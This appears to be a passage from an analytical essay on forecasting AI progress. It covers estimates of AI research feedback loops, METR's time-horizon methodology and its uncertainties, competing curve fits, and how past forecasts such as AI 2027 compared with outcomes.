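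Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, with 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024. Research compute per employee rose sharply as compute became cheaper relative to wages, and from this they estimated an elasticity of substitution between compute and labor of 2.58. An elasticity that high would let a large AI workforce get around a shortage of compute.

They then repeated the analysis with near-frontier experiments (training runs close in size to the largest models) as the input instead of raw compute. The largest models had grown faster than compute had become cheaper, so each near-frontier experiment had become more expensive relative to wages. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity near zero would mean that extra researchers are almost useless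 without more experiments.

The two results differ because they rest on different assumptions about how researchers test ideas. If small models give reliable answers, cheaper compute allows more tests. If researchers have to test ideas near full scale, each new generation of models makes a test more expensive. Even if researchers can learn from smaller models, the cost of a useful test still rises with the size of the largest model if that ability stays fixed. To prevent this, they would have to keep getting better at drawing conclusions from small experiments.

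The data can't show which assumption is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This choice holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also uncertain, because it falls to 0.89, below the crucial value of 1, when they calculate compute prices differently.

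### Why acceleration might be temporary

The epidemic-style ratio in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, called the reproduction number, has three parts:

reproduction number = share passed on × gain in research productivity / rate at which research gets harder

The share passed on is the part of AI's contribution that survives review, testing and training and reaches the next AI model. Quicker review of AI's work could raise this share even if the AI models stayed the same. In the basic version of the feedback model, more staff or chips speed up progress without changing the reproduction number, so fast progress doesn't prove that the number is above 1. A number only slightly above 1 would also be hard to detect at first, because the gains would grow slowly.

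Generation time also limits how fast gains can multiply. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a half-year cycle, the effect of an improvement could multiply by at most about 1.5 each cycle, or 2.25 each year, however many researchers the company had.

In one of the paper's scenarios, the reproduction number starts at 0.75. It rises to about 1.06 as more of AI's work reaches the next model, then falls below 1 again as research gets harder, before AI reaches the paper's threshold for AGI. AI still reaches that threshold in 13 years, compared with 24 years without feedback. In another scenario, the reproduction number never reaches 1, but AI still reaches the threshold sooner, in 21 years. The inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them, but the scenarios are a reason not to treat a reproduction number below 1 as a forecast of no speed-up.

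Cunningham and colleagues call a similar temporary acceleration a growth spurt. AI may greatly improve some algorithms but not others, and overall gains would slow once the ones it can't improve account for most of the cost. Some algorithms also have little room to improve. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, better code can at most double its speed.

In a METR experiment, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors needed roughly $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but had almost stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars. This was a single run, but it is what one would expect if agents use up the easy improvements first. A company that measured the feedback early in such a run could easily overestimate how long the feedback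 would last.

### Narrow and broad acceleration

The feedback loop needs only the capabilities that help improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish a narrow acceleration, confined to work such as programming and mathematics, from a broad one that also covers most economically valuable tasks. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, because AI can learn quickly where a computer can check the answers. Progress on messier work could remain slow because there is too little suitable data.

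For a broad acceleration, gains in algorithmic efficiency must also keep improving these other capabilities. Suppose the total feedback on algorithmic efficiency is 1.3, which is enough for it to accelerate. If every 1% rise in efficiency also reduced efficiency's effect on broad capability by 0.5%, the corresponding total for broad capability would be 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.8. Algorithms would improve faster and faster while growth in broad capability slowed. The ECI combines many tests into one score, so a threshold in ECI points can't distinguish this case from a broad acceleration.

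The calibration leaves out the kind of economic loop that Davidson and colleagues model, in which revenue from better models pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues exclude it mainly for simplicity and because they expect larger economic loops to be slower. Because of this loop, progress could accelerate even if the product of their three terms stayed below 1, but only while investment kept growing.

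### Data that would narrow the estimates

AI companies already have some of the missing data and could collect the rest. Besides the growth of algorithmic efficiency, the division of research spending and AI's share of technical advances, Cunningham and colleagues ask for:

- the training compute of models released since 2024, and gains in algorithmic efficiency at several model sizes;
- staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers and senior staff from junior staff;
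- trials that measure how much productivity rises with each increase in model capability, not just with the use of AI;
- trials that give teams different amounts of labour and experimental compute;
- AI's performance on real training problems without human help.

Trials with experimental compute would be expensive. As a cheaper alternative, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would have the same errors as other self-reports, but they would address the question that Whitfill and Wu couldn't answer with their data. *Recursive Criticality* adds two other useful measurements: how long an improvement takes to reach the next model, and how much of its benefit survives.

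Data on algorithmic efficiency should probably be the first priority. In the simulations in *Efficiency vs Capability*, knowing its growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurs in 85% of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency growth and in none of those in the slowest fifth. But the model leaves out experimental compute, so these percentages don't indicate how useful a trial of that bottleneck would be.

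## Do AI capability trends fit an exponential, an S-curve or something faster?

If AI's contribution to its own research were compounding, capability trends should keep getting steeper. AI companies haven't published the efficiency data that would show this directly, so forecasters mostly look for it in METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Forecasters have fitted exponentials, S-curves and steeper curves to the time horizon. Much of their disagreement comes from how METR produces each data point and how the forecasters fit a curve to the data.

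### From tasks to a trend line

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It times skilled contractors as they attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If METR has no usable times for a task, a researcher estimates how long the task would take. METR then gives each AI system several attempts at every task, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

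Next, METR fits a curve to each system's results. METR (2026) sets out the formula in a March note on its modelling choices. In a slightly rearranged form, it is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a task takes a person, h is the system's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, which roughly reproduces METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, a system succeeds on 82% of one-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks. The task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is h·(1/4)^(1/β), or only about 70 minutes.

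Finally, METR plots the logarithm of h against release date for the best systems of their time and fits a straight line, which is equivalent to fitting an exponential to h. METR doesn't use release dates in the earlier steps, so the method doesn't force the points to fall on a line.

In a January note, METR (2026) tried to correct the misreading that an AI system with a two-hour time horizon can work alone for two hours. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, and AI systems usually finish them several times faster. They also don't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

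### How the doubling time depends on the starting date

METR (2026) released the current version of the test, Time Horizon 1.1, in January. It has 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 of them take people at least eight hours, up from 14. The update changed many of the estimates, which the table gives in minutes.

| System | Release | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
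| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 |

The new tasks lowered the estimates for the older systems and raised them for the newer ones, which made the recent trend steeper. The doubling times below are in days.

| Start of the trend | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
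|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | 196 | 3.6x |
| 2023 | 165 | 131 | 6.9x |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 | 17x |

METR didn't retest systems from before 2023, so the first row combines new estimates with old ones.

Trends measured from later starting dates have shorter doubling times. Continuous acceleration would produce this pattern, but so would a single speed-up around 2024, because a later start leaves out more of the slow period. The later trends also use fewer systems. METR gives a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, but none for the trend since 2024.

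### Why values above 16 hours are unreliable

To find the task length at which a system fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the system often fails. If a system passed every task, any sufficiently large value for that length would fit its results. None of METR's tasks takes more than 30 hours, and it has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long ones. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

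Opus 4.6, released in February, was already close to that limit, at about 12 hours. That estimate has a very wide confidence interval, which *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) attributes to the best systems having nearly exhausted the test. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which had penalised large values of β and so made every curve slightly too flat. For a system near the end of the task range, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the penalty inflated the time horizon. METR removed the penalty on 3 March 2026, which lowered the estimates for recent systems by up to 20%.

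The March note then tried other reasonable changes. Their effects on Opus 4.6 were large.

| Analysis | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Corrected method | 11 h 59 min |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a pass | about 9 h |
| Adjusting for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusting for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

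In the second row, better results on easy tasks lower the time horizon because of a quirk in the method. A few surprising failures on easy tasks flatten the whole curve, so removing them makes it steeper and lowers the time horizon.

The adjustment for errors matters because METR's task lengths are rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual contractors' times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest tend to be there partly because someone overestimated their length. METR considers its adjustment very uncertain.

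The private tasks are the roughly 85% whose contents METR hasn't published. Opus 4.6 did unusually well on a few public research engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on them, and METR suspects the difference mostly reflects how much a handful of tasks can change the result.

This uncertainty has little effect on the long trend. Between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, the time horizon doubled about every 138 days if Opus 4.6 is at 12 hours, and every 163 days if it is at 5 hours 20 minutes. The uncertainty matters much more for claims of a recent speed-up. Opus 4.6 appeared two and a half months after Opus 4.5, whose corrected time horizon is 293 minutes. If Opus 4.6 is at 12 hours, the time horizon was doubling in less than two months. On the private tasks alone, it was doubling about every four and a half months, assuming the result for Opus 4.5 hardly changes, as for most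 systems. Lee was therefore right to warn in April that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

### One change of speed or continuing acceleration?

METR's original paper compared three curves for systems released up to March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. This is evidence against hyperbolic growth over that period, but it doesn't rule out milder acceleration.

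METR's January figures don't show steadily accelerating growth, in which each doubling would take less time than the one before. GPT-4o had a time horizon of 5 or 6 minutes in May 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes nine months later, a doubling every 80 to 90 days. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, each doubling took about 113 days. Comparisons between single systems are rough, but these look more like a single change in the growth rate in 2024 than continuing acceleration.

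The ECI has a similar pattern. Epoch AI calculated that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. Using data up to September 2026, it later estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. At 5 points per doubling of the time horizon, either rate means a doubling roughly every four months, close to METR's 131 days. The arrival of reasoning models in September 2024 could explain a single speed-up.

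Later results point the same way, though they are harder to interpret. The title of METR's November 2026 update (Kinniment et al.) describes capabilities as both "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, between METR's January estimates of 89 and 131 days. These figures are second-hand and come from the longer tasks in METR's November update, but they suggest that the exponential trend had neither flattened nor become much steeper.

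### An S-curve fitted to the same data

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) reached a very different result. It fitted an S-curve to METR's old estimates for 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, which would mean that the fastest growth was already over.

The result depends heavily on fitting the time horizon itself, whereas METR fits its logarithm. Suppose a curve is 20% too high for each of four systems.

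| System | Time horizon (minutes) | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.4 | 1.2 | 0.07 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 125 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 762 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 | 1,197 | 0.07 |

When error is measured in minutes, the same percentage error counts about 1,000 times as much for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as for GPT-4. A curve fitted to minimise that error therefore follows the last few systems closely and is barely affected by the first few years. Across those last few systems, the time horizon happened to rise in roughly a straight line, which resembles the middle of an S-curve.

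Fitting the logarithm of the time horizon seems better because METR's measurement errors are roughly proportional to the horizon. The confidence interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs from 81 to 411 minutes, so the S-curve relies most on the values that are least certain in minutes. But fitting logarithms gives the rough estimates for GPT-2 and other early systems as much weight as the estimates for recent systems.

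Ge and colleagues also propose a model with two parts:

time horizon = γ₁ × base ability × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning ability)

Base ability and reasoning ability each follow an S-curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. The reasoning term is zero for systems that don't use reasoning. The two parts are multiplied because reasoning makes a strong base model more useful. In the fitted model, base ability reached its inflection point on 21 November 2024, soon after the first reasoning model appeared, and reasoning ability would reach its inflection point on 6 June 2026. This is the familiar pattern of one S-curve following another. The two-part model gives nearly the same forecasts as METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

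To compare the curves, they calculated the mean squared error of each in predicting the time horizon.

| Curve | What the fitting procedure aimed at | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | Time horizons | 27 |
| Two-part model with S-curves | Success on tasks | 204 |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of time horizons | 340 |
| Two-part model with flexible curves | Success on tasks | 512 |
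| Two-part model with exponentials | Success on tasks | 2,875 |

The single S-curve has by far the lowest error, but it is also the only curve fitted to minimise this particular error, so the comparison can be misleading. For example, the two-part model with exponentials (last row) turns into a single exponential like METR's when γ₂ is close to zero, so fitting it to minimise this error would have given 340 or less. Its actual error of 2,875 comes from the fitting procedure and is little evidence about whether growth is exponential.

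Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They warn that the comparison isn't fair, that their models have more parameters, and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and say they are only showing how fragile existing forecasts are, not offering a rigorous one of their own.

### The ceiling of the S-curve

Their single S-curve does imply a forecast, though, because an S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The systems on either side of the inflection date, 6 June 2025, were o3, at 94 minutes, and Grok 4, at 109. If the curve passed between them at about 100 minutes, its ceiling is about 200 minutes, or 3.3 hours.

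Opus 4.5 had already exceeded this 3.3-hour ceiling, reaching 4 hours 49 minutes on the same old tasks. METR published that result in December 2025, but the paper didn't include Opus 4.5 among its 15 systems. The confidence interval started at 1 hour 50 minutes, so the result alone didn't refute the curve. Opus 4.6 was far stronger evidence, because even the lowest estimate in the earlier table, 5 hours 20 minutes, is well above the ceiling. If GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is a working week, it is about 12 times the ceiling. The newer tasks tend to give higher values, but the largest increase for any system METR retested was 55%, far too small to explain the gap.

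METR's original exponential would also have underestimated Opus 4.6. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes and doubling every 196 days gives about 3.4 hours for February 2026, almost exactly the ceiling of the S-curve. Doubling every 131 days gives about 6 hours, and doubling every 89 days gives about 15. So Opus 4.6 was evidence for the faster recent trend, and against both the S-curve and METR's original seven-month doubling time.

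### How long an unexplained trend might last

Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, by ranking the paper first in a mock hall of fame for S-curves that forecasters predicted too early. His main evidence was that the next system was far above the fitted curve. That is a fair criticism of this S-curve, but it doesn't refute the more general point that the data can't rule out a later plateau.

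Alexander's own default is Lindy's law, which forecasts from a trend's age alone. He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it ends within another two years is then

2 / (7 + 2) ≈ 22%

By the same formula, the trend has a 50% chance of lasting at least another seven years. This is the median, though Alexander calls it the average. The formula's average is infinite because a few trends would last extremely long.

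The result depends on when the trend began.

| Starting point | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, Alexander's date for GPT-1 | 9 years | 18% |
| 2019, his start of the current era | 7 years | 22% |
| 2024, when growth sped up | 2 years | 50% |

Alexander's explanation of the rule seems to support the last row, because he counts from the last time a trend changed shape. On that reading, the current doubling time has an even chance of changing by 2028. The change could be a speed-up or a plateau, since the rule covers both.

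The formula assumes that we encountered the trend at a random point and that its cause is unknown. Alexander himself wonders what his choice of probability distribution would mean for AI. One can't test the formula on a single trend. In 1976, just as the airspeed record stalled for good, the formula would have given it about a 3% chance of stalling within two years, but events with a 3% probability do happen. Forecasters also know a lot about AI's inputs. Anthropic's spending on computing power can't keep growing fourfold a year for another seven years, and a forecast that uses this fact should be better than one that relies only on the trend's age.

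### Whether equal multiples are equal gains

Even if the line on METR's chart stayed straight, each doubling might not mean the same amount of progress. METR's curve treats each doubling of task length as an equal step in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems.

They used item-response theory, which test designers use to estimate the difficulty of exam questions and the ability of students from the same set of answers. Here, the AI systems are the students. Their model estimates each task's difficulty from the results of every system that attempted it, and allows the relation between difficulty and the time humans take to be nonlinear where that fits the data better.

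Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. A system whose time horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian tested their model on groups of tasks they had not used to fit it, and it did better than a version of METR's model on all 12 measures, mainly for systems with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the two methods nearly agree.

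The best systems passed through the flat range in 2023 and 2024. GPT-4 was at about 4 minutes, and Lee gives 40 minutes for o1, from December 2024. The faster growth since 2024 also appears when Nguyen and Fithian plot their estimates of each system's ability directly, without converting them into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates almost coincide with METR's time horizons. This is evidence against attributing the speed-up to the flat range, where tasks were all about equally hard. METR also places each system using its results on all the tasks, which limits the flat range's influence. The shape of METR's trend therefore seems more trustworthy than the number of minutes attached to each system, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth.

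They warn that difficulty may also rise unusually slowly or quickly with length in some ranges of longer tasks. If it hardly rises between 20 and 80 hours, for example, a small improvement could double the time horizon twice. The time horizon of one working week reported for GPT-6 Astra falls in a range where nobody outside METR has yet published a check for this.

### Time horizons on real research tasks

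METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because a program has to be able to score them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, in the company's own research, its agents' success rate rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

One can put these figures into METR's formula, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths in the two groups. The results are very rough because two groups of tasks are just enough to determine the formula's two unknowns.

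| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 h 10 min |
| 80% time horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% time horizon doubles about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, but it is far shorter than a working week. The 80% time horizon barely changes, but that estimate deserves little weight because it extrapolates the curve to tasks much shorter than two hours, for which these figures contain no data.

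*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay by Ramez Naam, argues that on real work inside OpenAI, the 80% time horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extensions of METR's chart predicted, and that the gap keeps widening. METR, by contrast, finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% on its own tasks. Naam's argument about the level of performance is convincing, but a few months of data from one company are not enough to decide between his view and METR's on the rate of growth, especially since the tasks that researchers give to agents probably change as the agents improve.

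### Telling feedback from investment

Curve fitting can rule out particular curves, such as an S-curve with a ceiling of 3.3 hours, but it can't find a ceiling far above the latest data or identify why progress sped up or slowed down.

For example, the earlier estimates for the Llama models imply that the time horizon grows as training compute to the power 0.62. If compute grew fivefold a year and nothing else changed, the time horizon would double about every 8.3 months. If a company began increasing its compute tenfold a year, the doubling time would fall to 5.8 months. The trend would become steeper even if AI did none of the research, and forecasters couldn't distinguish this from feedback using a chart of time horizons alone.

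Forecasters therefore also need data on inputs. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026, including training, compute and results for unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving close to twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute wasn't the cause. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considered that share very uncertain.

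This is the strongest evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development. It also revises Anthropic's September report of no sustained doubling. METR's central estimate of the acceleration on a benchmark index was 1.9 times, compared with 1.7 times in Anthropic's report on the model Haiku 5.5, because METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, the rough method from the section on trials implies that algorithms were improving about 2.2 to 3.3 times as fast as before.

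The evidence has serious gaps. Anthropic removed most of the material METR considered most useful from the published report, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. The index covers work that is easy to check. METR also notes that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speed-up.

A doubling of speed also doesn't show that progress is compounding. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* acknowledges that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. The unreleased models make a single jump less likely, but they would also fit a one-off increase in the rate of progress. METR's 95% interval for the 1.9 figure, 1.5 to 2.8 times, is too wide to show whether the rate is still rising. To find out, METR would have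 to repeat the measurement over several model generations and see whether the multiple kept growing while compute and staff continued to grow at the same rates as before.

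## How forecasts of AI progress have performed

Forecasters of AI progress mostly extend a trend, model the inputs and feedback, or ask experts and crowds. All three methods have now produced forecasts for specific dates that anyone can compare with what happened.

### Extending a trend

In its 2025 paper on the time horizon, METR forecast that within five years AI would manage many software tasks that take people a month, if the horizon kept doubling every seven months. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes in February 2025, that trend reaches about 6 hours in September 2026, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Faisal relays a figure of about a working week, or 40 hours, for Astra, which the trend doesn't reach until spring 2028. By that figure, the forecast was about a year and a half too slow.

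Doubling every four months would have given about 24 hours, which is much closer. METR had noted in the paper that progress might have sped up in 2024, but a year is a short record, and forecasts from short records had large errors for older technologies. The simple trend's forecast was too low but still far more accurate than the S-curve with a ceiling of 3.3 hours.

Extrapolations over decades have a worse record. Fisher and Severini (2025) recall in *Making AI Inevitable* that the historian Henry Adams extended the growth of coal extraction to progress in general, predicting in 1909 that the rate of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Theodore Modis, the critic of Kurzweil, made the opposite mistake in 2005, when he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at about 72%. About 92% of Americans now use the internet.

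Erdil objects more generally to relying on extrapolation alone. He accepts that it often works best for tasks that AI can already partly do, but argues that it gives little guidance on tasks that AI can't yet do at all. In 2012, for example, Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far their field had come towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years. Extrapolating from their answers put human-level AI a century or more away. A year later, an influential study of jobs at risk from computers assumed that programmers would have to specify in advance how a machine should handle every situation. Deep learning soon made that assumption obsolete.

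Erdil criticises the economist Daron Acemoglu for the same reason. Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. In Erdil's rough reconstruction of the estimate, language models can help with 20% of tasks, and automation is profitable for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. Costs on these tasks fall by 15%, which raises productivity there by about 18%, and 4.6% of 18% is about 0.8%. The calculation is reasonable for AI slightly better than that of 2024, but it leaves out anything AI learns to do later.

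Erdil's alternative starts from the human brain. Evolution produced the brain's learning algorithm using at most about 10^45 FLOP, while AI developers had used perhaps 10^26 to 10^30 by early 2025. That leaves 15 to 19 tenfold increases before developers reach 10^45 FLOP, and Erdil assumes that each is equally likely to be the one that produces an algorithm as good as the brain's. He expected developers to make three of these increases by 2030, which gives a chance of roughly 16% to 20%. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, but says the true figure should be significantly higher because developers have advantages that evolution lacked.

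Erdil's replacement for extrapolation at least allows for abilities that nobody has seen yet. But its answer depends almost entirely on the assumption that every tenfold increase is equally likely to succeed, and there is little evidence for that. Erdil's criticism of extrapolation is convincing, but the case for the replacement is less convincing.

### Modelling the feedback

The best-known forecast based on feedback is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, AI fully automates coding early in 2027, speeds up its own research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year.

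AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, already had a good forecasting record. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of his co-authors, judges a scenario he wrote in 2021 about the next five years to be almost entirely right. Some events happened earlier than he predicted. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025, and the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, not 2024. The rise in AI propaganda that he expected did not happen.

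The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 and concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in its AI 2027 scenario (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026).

| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified (software problems), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
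| First $500 billion valuation of an AI company | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The grade depends on the graders' choices. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%. The individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but 7 of the 15 were about computing power, which the graders didn't want to weight so heavily. METR's time horizon was growing at 66% of the pace on the project's published graph, but that graph contained an error, and the figure against a corrected version was 104%.

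The score for how much AI speeds up research was only 17%. In an exchange at Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that this was mostly because, after making the forecast, the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that by August 2026 the estimate had moved towards 75%, with a range of 70% to 90%. Some of the change came from new results, but they had also dropped older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and, among those, the SWE-bench prediction that had missed.

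The group converts pace into a date by stretching the time between publication and the milestone:

date = 2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) / pace

If the same pace continues, full automation of coding would arrive in early 2028 at 60%, around August 2027 at 75%, and in March 2027 at 90%.

The scenario wasn't every forecaster's median, so a pace below 100% doesn't mean that they all overestimated the speed of progress. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Lifland's own median for a similar milestone was 2030, which corresponds to a pace of about 37% by the formula above. Progress at 65% was therefore slower than in the scenario but faster than Lifland had expected.

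### How the group's medians moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland first moved their forecasts later, then earlier. The table gives their median forecasts for two milestones. The earlier milestone is an Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep for coding than its entire human engineering staff. The later one is a Superhuman AI Researcher, when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

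| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | around the end of 2028 | – |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mainly to METR's newer tasks and to the coding ability of Claude Opus 4.6.

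In August, the group added a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up coding. It assumes that the gain above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that the current uplift was 2, that the gain doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder at about May 2028. If the current uplift were 1.2, the top of the range he took from METR's second trial, the date would be about a year later.

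Two other methods, based on time horizons and on revenue, gave similar dates. AI Futures Project found this somewhat encouraging, and Kokotajlo felt somewhat more confident. But the same few people had chosen the inputs for all three methods, so the agreement was weaker evidence than it looked.

Three months later, METR published its report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert METR's estimates into a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 times (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Even in the group's most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. That speed-up put AI's contribution five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*.

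Other forecasters were also surprised. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But the low end of METR's range for the overall acceleration is 1.3. If AI accounts for 80% of that acceleration, the speed-up is about 1.24, which is within the range Greenblatt expected. The models may therefore have been badly wrong or nearly right, depending on where in METR's range the true figure lies.

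Measured by time horizon, progress is far behind *AI 2027*, even though AI's estimated contribution to research is ahead of that scenario. A central trajectory at the scenario's speed has AI completing tasks of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the latest benchmark-based estimate at about 9 hours, 33 times the 16 minutes it finds for OpenAI's real research tasks. One possible explanation is that AI speeds up research well before it can handle very long tasks alone. Another is that METR's estimate is too high. Lifland and colleagues have looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

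Forecasters who adjusted the models by judgement did no better in the end. In August, Lifland wrote that his 2030 median for a superhuman coder looked more accurate than the December 2028 date from his old model. But by November, he expected a more demanding milestone in 2027.

### Asking experts and crowds

The AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI trends, asked 421 people to predict how far AI would progress by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results. Most respondents found the survey through the AI Digest's own channels, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were not typical experts.

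| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
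| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was more accurate than a forecast of no change on revenue and on every benchmark, though only narrowly on SWE-bench. On public concern, a forecast of no change would have been more accurate, missing by less than 0.2 percentage points, compared with almost 1.4 for the median.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later did about equally well at short-term forecasts, so a good short-term record doesn't help much in choosing between their long-term views. Epoch AI notes that Erdil and Lifland disagree mainly about how much benchmark gains mean, not about how quickly they will come.

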